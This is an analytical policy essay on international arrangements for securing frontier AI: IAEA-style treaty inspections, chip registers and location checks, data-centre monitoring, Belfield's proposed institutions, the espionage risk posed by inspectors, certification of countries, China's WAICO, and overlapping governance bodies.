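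Governments should therefore choose members according to what they want to share. Methods for testing ordinary capabilities and minimum rules for identity checks should be open to every country, because they reveal few secrets and work better the more countries use them. Hacking tests and restricted models should stay within a small group. That group should still use them to help outsiders, for instance by searching the central bank's code, because this would also protect its own members' banks. The Paris Declaration's mix of governments and companies might suit this work better than Pax Silica, because Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the declaration, although the United States did not.

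The American draft letter's approach would make this division much harder. If the central bank's country had to give up the Shanghai organisation to stay in the American coalition, it might well choose Shanghai, which at least offers it training. The United States would then be less likely to persuade that country to check who rents its computers, and American banks would be no safer.

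## A treaty organisation with powers of inspection

Members of a small group can share a restricted model because they trust each other to keep it secure. The United States and China lack that trust, so a promise by either to guard its models or limit their training would mean little unless the other could check it. Some researchers therefore propose a treaty organisation with its own inspectors. No such organisation yet exists for AI.

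The strongest form of treaty would require every member to make its developers protect the weights of their most capable models, and to declare its large stocks of AI chips. A secretariat would keep the records and write detailed rules. Inspectors would visit data centres and developers' offices, sometimes at short notice. A council of member governments would judge breaches and could tell the other members to stop selling chips to an offender.

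*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that gives an idea of how intrusive inspections might be, although it is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training, not theft. Members would accept continuous monitoring, partly by on-site inspectors, of how every declared chip cluster is used. If the treaty's technical body could not tell whether chips were being used for forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off.

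### How nuclear safeguards work

Most such proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the states with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament.

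The inspections work roughly like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, looking for hidden pipes or rooms.
2. The plant's operator measures and records all the material that arrives, leaves or stays.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors count and measure the material themselves. If they still have doubts, the agency can ask for a special inspection.
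5. If the agency's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 511 kg, 9 kg is missing, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. In a large plant, ordinary measurement errors can exceed 8 kg, so the agency also needs seals and cameras.

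The IAEA's inspection system is better at checking what a state has declared than at finding what it has hidden. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA later wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors broader access, but joining it is voluntary, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes as a central weakness. In North Korea, inspectors' samples did suggest in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported this to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea still went on to test a bomb in 2006.

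### What the comparison with AI assumes

For inspections to work as well for AI, five things would have to be true:

1. The dangerous material is scarce, countable and slow to produce.
2. Inspectors can find what a state has not declared.
3. The states that matter most gain enough to let inspectors in.
4. A state that breaks the treaty suffers for it.
5. Inspectors can do their work without learning secrets that would help an attacker.

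Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store's accounts, but copying model weights does not, because the original stays where it was. The copy also fits on a portable drive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress such differences, along with the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that making a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible. If training keeps growing at its past rate, a frontier model in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Training on that scale would be hard to hide. This is a good answer for training but does not help much with theft, since running a stolen model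 takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Nuclear safeguards also address a different danger from theft, since they check whether a state is secretly diverting its own material. States have kept control of protecting that material from thieves, and the IAEA sends experts to review a country's guards and fences only when the country invites them. A treaty body that inspected developers' defences against theft would therefore have a power that governments have not given the IAEA even over plutonium.

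The bargain is also harder to strike. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, decide for themselves which civilian plants to open. But those two countries have most of the frontier developers, so an AI treaty would have to start with states that the nuclear one exempts. American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The two sides had similar weapons, and each learned something it wanted to know. An American government that believes it leads in AI may think it would reveal more to China through inspections than it would learn.

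Nor could the Security Council do much about a breach by either country, because both have a veto.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

AI chips come much closer to meeting the first assumption. Belfield points out that each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips. He suggests a register of who owns each one, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

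Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, a random sample of 300 entries in the register has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the operator has moved only 100, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling would therefore be good at detecting the diversion of enough chips for a large secret training cluster, but not of the few machines a spy agency would need to run a stolen model.

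Inspectors could also use a chip's response time to help prove where it is. Their computer sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of that computer. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so it is hard to make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

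*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's gates as highly feasible, requiring less than two years' work. Both sides would watch which chips entered and left, as American and Soviet inspectors once did with missiles. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

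These methods can show that the chips are still there but not what they are being used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control, most of which rely on people to find that out. Seven use on-site inspectors and five use tamper-proof cameras, while only four use monitoring devices on or near the chips. Three would have someone rerun a declared computation to check whether it gives the same result.

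The monitoring devices are at an earlier stage. One approach measures the electric current a chip draws, which may differ between training a model and answering customers' questions. A sensor outside the chip could then give a warning without reading any data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from only one type of Nvidia processor, the H200 NVL, on equipment provided by a specialist company. A data centre with many kinds of chip and an operator trying to disguise its work would be a far harder test.

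Undeclared sites are the biggest weakness, as they were in Iraq. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check new buildings for hidden rooms, question the companies that supply cooling and power equipment, and look into implausible declarations, for example if a leading AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites, which are easier to hide. Records of who has held each chip and protection for whistleblowers would still help.

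### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It combines inspections with national law, trade controls and a joint project to build frontier models:

| Institution | What it would add to security | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Governments learn of large training runs in advance, check how developers protect weights, and may block a release | National legislation |
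| International AI Agency | Common security standards, and some assurance that other countries enforce them | Domestic regulators whose work it can monitor |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A penalty, because countries that the agency finds non-compliant cannot import the best chips | The agency's findings, and the few countries that make the chips |
| Allied public-private partnership | Frontier training takes place at shared, heavily guarded sites | The United States, its allies and the companies agreeing to pay for and run it |

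Without the chips agreement, the agency could only criticise a country that ignored its findings. Exporters, in turn, would need the agency because they would otherwise have no neutral way to decide who deserved chips. Neither the agency nor the agreement would have much to check until countries had passed their own laws. Belfield expects progress to take years or decades, with data centre inspections as the agency's last stage. The IAEA took until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, to agree its standard terms for inspections.

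The chips agreement is the most original part, and it might work for many countries. Chips go out of date too fast for any country to stockpile enough of them, so the threat to cut off supplies would last. Belfield admits that the agreement would tempt people to smuggle chips, and that states such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it, as many states resent the divide between nuclear haves and have-nots. The threat would also have little force against the United States, which designs most of the chips and whose allies run the rest of the supply chain. China could respond by making more of its own chips.

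The partnership depends least on the other three, and it could improve security without any inspectors from rival states. If five developers each had a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%. A single shared site with equally good defences would reduce that to 10%. But every hostile intelligence service would then concentrate on that site, and one disloyal employee could give away all five companies' work.

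Belfield's proposal has less to build on now than when he wrote it. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order whose reporting rules the paper would have extended. The network of testing institutes, which Belfield hoped would grow into the agency, now focuses on measurement. He also expected the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out, partly for fear of espionage. Such an agency could raise standards among allies, but it could not tell the US government what Chinese developers were doing, which is the main reason to want inspectors.

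### Inspectors as a route for espionage

An inspector has to learn where a developer's defences are weak to judge whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. That knowledge is almost as valuable to a spy as the model weights. Governments have good reason to worry that inspection teams might include spies. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked under cover on the UN teams that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes.

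One safeguard is to use mixed teams. If an American, a Brazilian and a Chinese inspector make each visit together, none of them can easily invent a finding, conceal one or wander off alone. However, three governments may then learn what the team saw. States can also reject individual IAEA inspectors, which helps to keep out suspected spies but is easy to abuse. In 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran.

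Another safeguard is to control what inspectors see and keep all records on the premises. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, a company facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. Belfield would similarly limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring devices. But inspectors still remember what they see. In the 1990s, according to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

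The draft treaty on superintelligence would let sensitive facilities replace some of the foreign inspectors' physical access with automated checks. That is probably the only way to get such facilities into a treaty, but it would also rely most heavily on the newest technology at the sites where a mistake would do the most harm.

The automated checks have a trust problem of their own, because the device that does the checking contains a processor. If the Americans built it, China may suspect that it leaks data, and if the Chinese built it, the Americans may suspect that it hides violations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this:

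1. Taps on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world copy the traffic, using simple optical splitters that contain no processor.
2. Equipment computes a hash of the traffic, the same kind of short number that lets users check a downloaded model. The auditor keeps the hashes and sees nothing else.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a special facility, which checks it without revealing it to the auditor. If the operator has altered anything, the hash no longer matches.

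Another device, a gateway, would remove signals that hashes cannot catch, such as a message hidden in the timing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design covers only the cables that have taps, so it would miss an employee who walked out with a drive. But by controlling the data leaving the building on those cables, a gateway could help the developer stop thieves as well as reassure the auditor.

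*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers ordinary visits by inspectors deployable now, although they require a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring of a site. It also cites earlier work that found the most demanding audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Those audits would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

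Even with perfect verification devices, inspectors would still have to examine a developer's defences. A cryptographic proof can show that a cluster did only what its owner declared, without revealing the details, but it cannot show that the developer vets its engineers properly or would notice an intruder within an hour. The developer will want the inspectors to come from its own government.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

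Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify whole jurisdictions. The body would check whether a country has adequate rules and a regulator able to enforce them, and leave inspections of developers to that regulator. The proposal is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how governments supervise their airlines. Belfield contrasts this with an IAEA-style agency that inspects companies and facilities, though he regards the two as ends of a spectrum.

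Certification of countries largely avoids the inspector problem. Foreign auditors could read the law, check the regulator's budget and staff, and see statistics on how often its own testers had stolen a dummy file, without needing to know how they did it. The drawback is that a respected regulator can still make a terrible mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration was one of the world's most admired aviation authorities when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other.

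ICAO has no power to ground an airline, but other governments act on its findings. After its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. This works because each country controls its own airports and has other airlines to choose from.

Certification would provide less leverage in AI. Under current law, the EU might well pass a test on protecting model weights and the United States might fail. Other countries would then have to refuse the best American models, which many of them are trying hard to get. Certification would put more pressure on a small country that wanted to host a developer and needed foreign customers.

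### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A treaty organisation for AI exists on paper, but it has no inspectors. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has been setting up in Shanghai, began with 29 signatories on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

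Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- helping members to build up their skills and institutions
- coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation, including on open-source AI
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work
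- cooperating with other international organisations

The agreement's aims include "safe, secure" AI, but none of these functions involves inspecting anyone, handling incidents or requiring a developer to protect its weights. Magliveras thinks that WAICO might one day produce binding rules without a further treaty. Its mandate to coordinate rules seems a weak basis for that, and a separate basis for inspections would be even harder to find. WAICO may also accept money from companies if its council approves, which would be awkward for an inspectorate.

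WAICO may soon start work, because its agreement needs only one more country to take effect. The agreement requires three ratifications, and China's was the first, as Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports. The Russian government accepted the agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

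The organisation's council is to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present can carry a decision. Two-thirds of all members must attend a meeting, so if all 38 ratified, the quorum would be 26 and as few as 18 could decide for everyone. Russia, which wanted consensus in talks on AI at the Security Council, has accepted a rule here that gives dissenting members less protection.

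According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and UN Secretary-General Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Most members have few AI companies of their own, so training and access to technology are worth more to them than inspections of foreign laboratories. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether these members will shape the organisation's standards or adopt China's.

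WAICO's council can set up working groups, and one of them could still help members adopt basic security measures. But SESEC's list of members did not include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan or India, so WAICO has no prospect of supervising the American developers.

### Dividing the work among existing bodies

Another possibility is to have no central organisation. In 2004 the political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. They were writing about seeds and plant genes, which trade, farming and environmental treaties each covered in part. Joseph Nye later applied the idea to cyberspace. AI security already looks like a regime complex, with standards bodies writing requirements, response teams dealing with attacks, testing institutes measuring models,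 and diplomats at the UN arguing about state conduct.

The main argument for leaving the work to existing bodies is speed. Response teams can help a victim immediately, whereas a treaty could take years to negotiate and several more to ratify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal for the United States and China to set up an initial agency by 2028, which would be very fast by the IAEA's standards. Existing bodies also have the right specialists. A central bank would rather discuss its payment system with the Financial Stability Board than with a new organisation staffed mostly by arms inspectors. And if one body fails, or the United States refuses to join it, the others can carry on.

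Dividing the work among separate bodies leaves some subjects uncovered. WAICO and the UN's two AI bodies, for instance, all exclude military uses. Kenya belongs to both the testing network and WAICO, but neither would require anyone to tell a Kenyan power company that thieves had copied a dangerous model. Small countries suffer most from this arrangement because they cannot afford to send competent people to six sets of meetings.

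A state can also choose whichever body suits it, a practice known as forum shopping. Russia disliked the Budapest Convention and got the UN to adopt a different cybercrime treaty. A government that found one group's rules on protecting model weights too strict could join another and still truthfully claim to be cooperating internationally. Competition between forums is sometimes healthy, since a slow or captured body loses members, but for security rules it is mostly harmful because attackers benefit from the weakest ones.

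Governments could close some of the gaps by agreeing which body leads on each task, starting with warnings about stolen models, and by letting countries outside that body receive the warnings. Such an agreement would be much easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspectors, but it would not give the United States and China the reliable evidence about each other that inspectors could.

But the two countries could test whether that is possible before agreeing a treaty. Each could let the other monitor the gate of one ordinary commercial data centre for a year. During that time, testing institutes would try to smuggle chips past the cameras and data past a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose. Neither side would have to show the other a frontier model or the defences around it.
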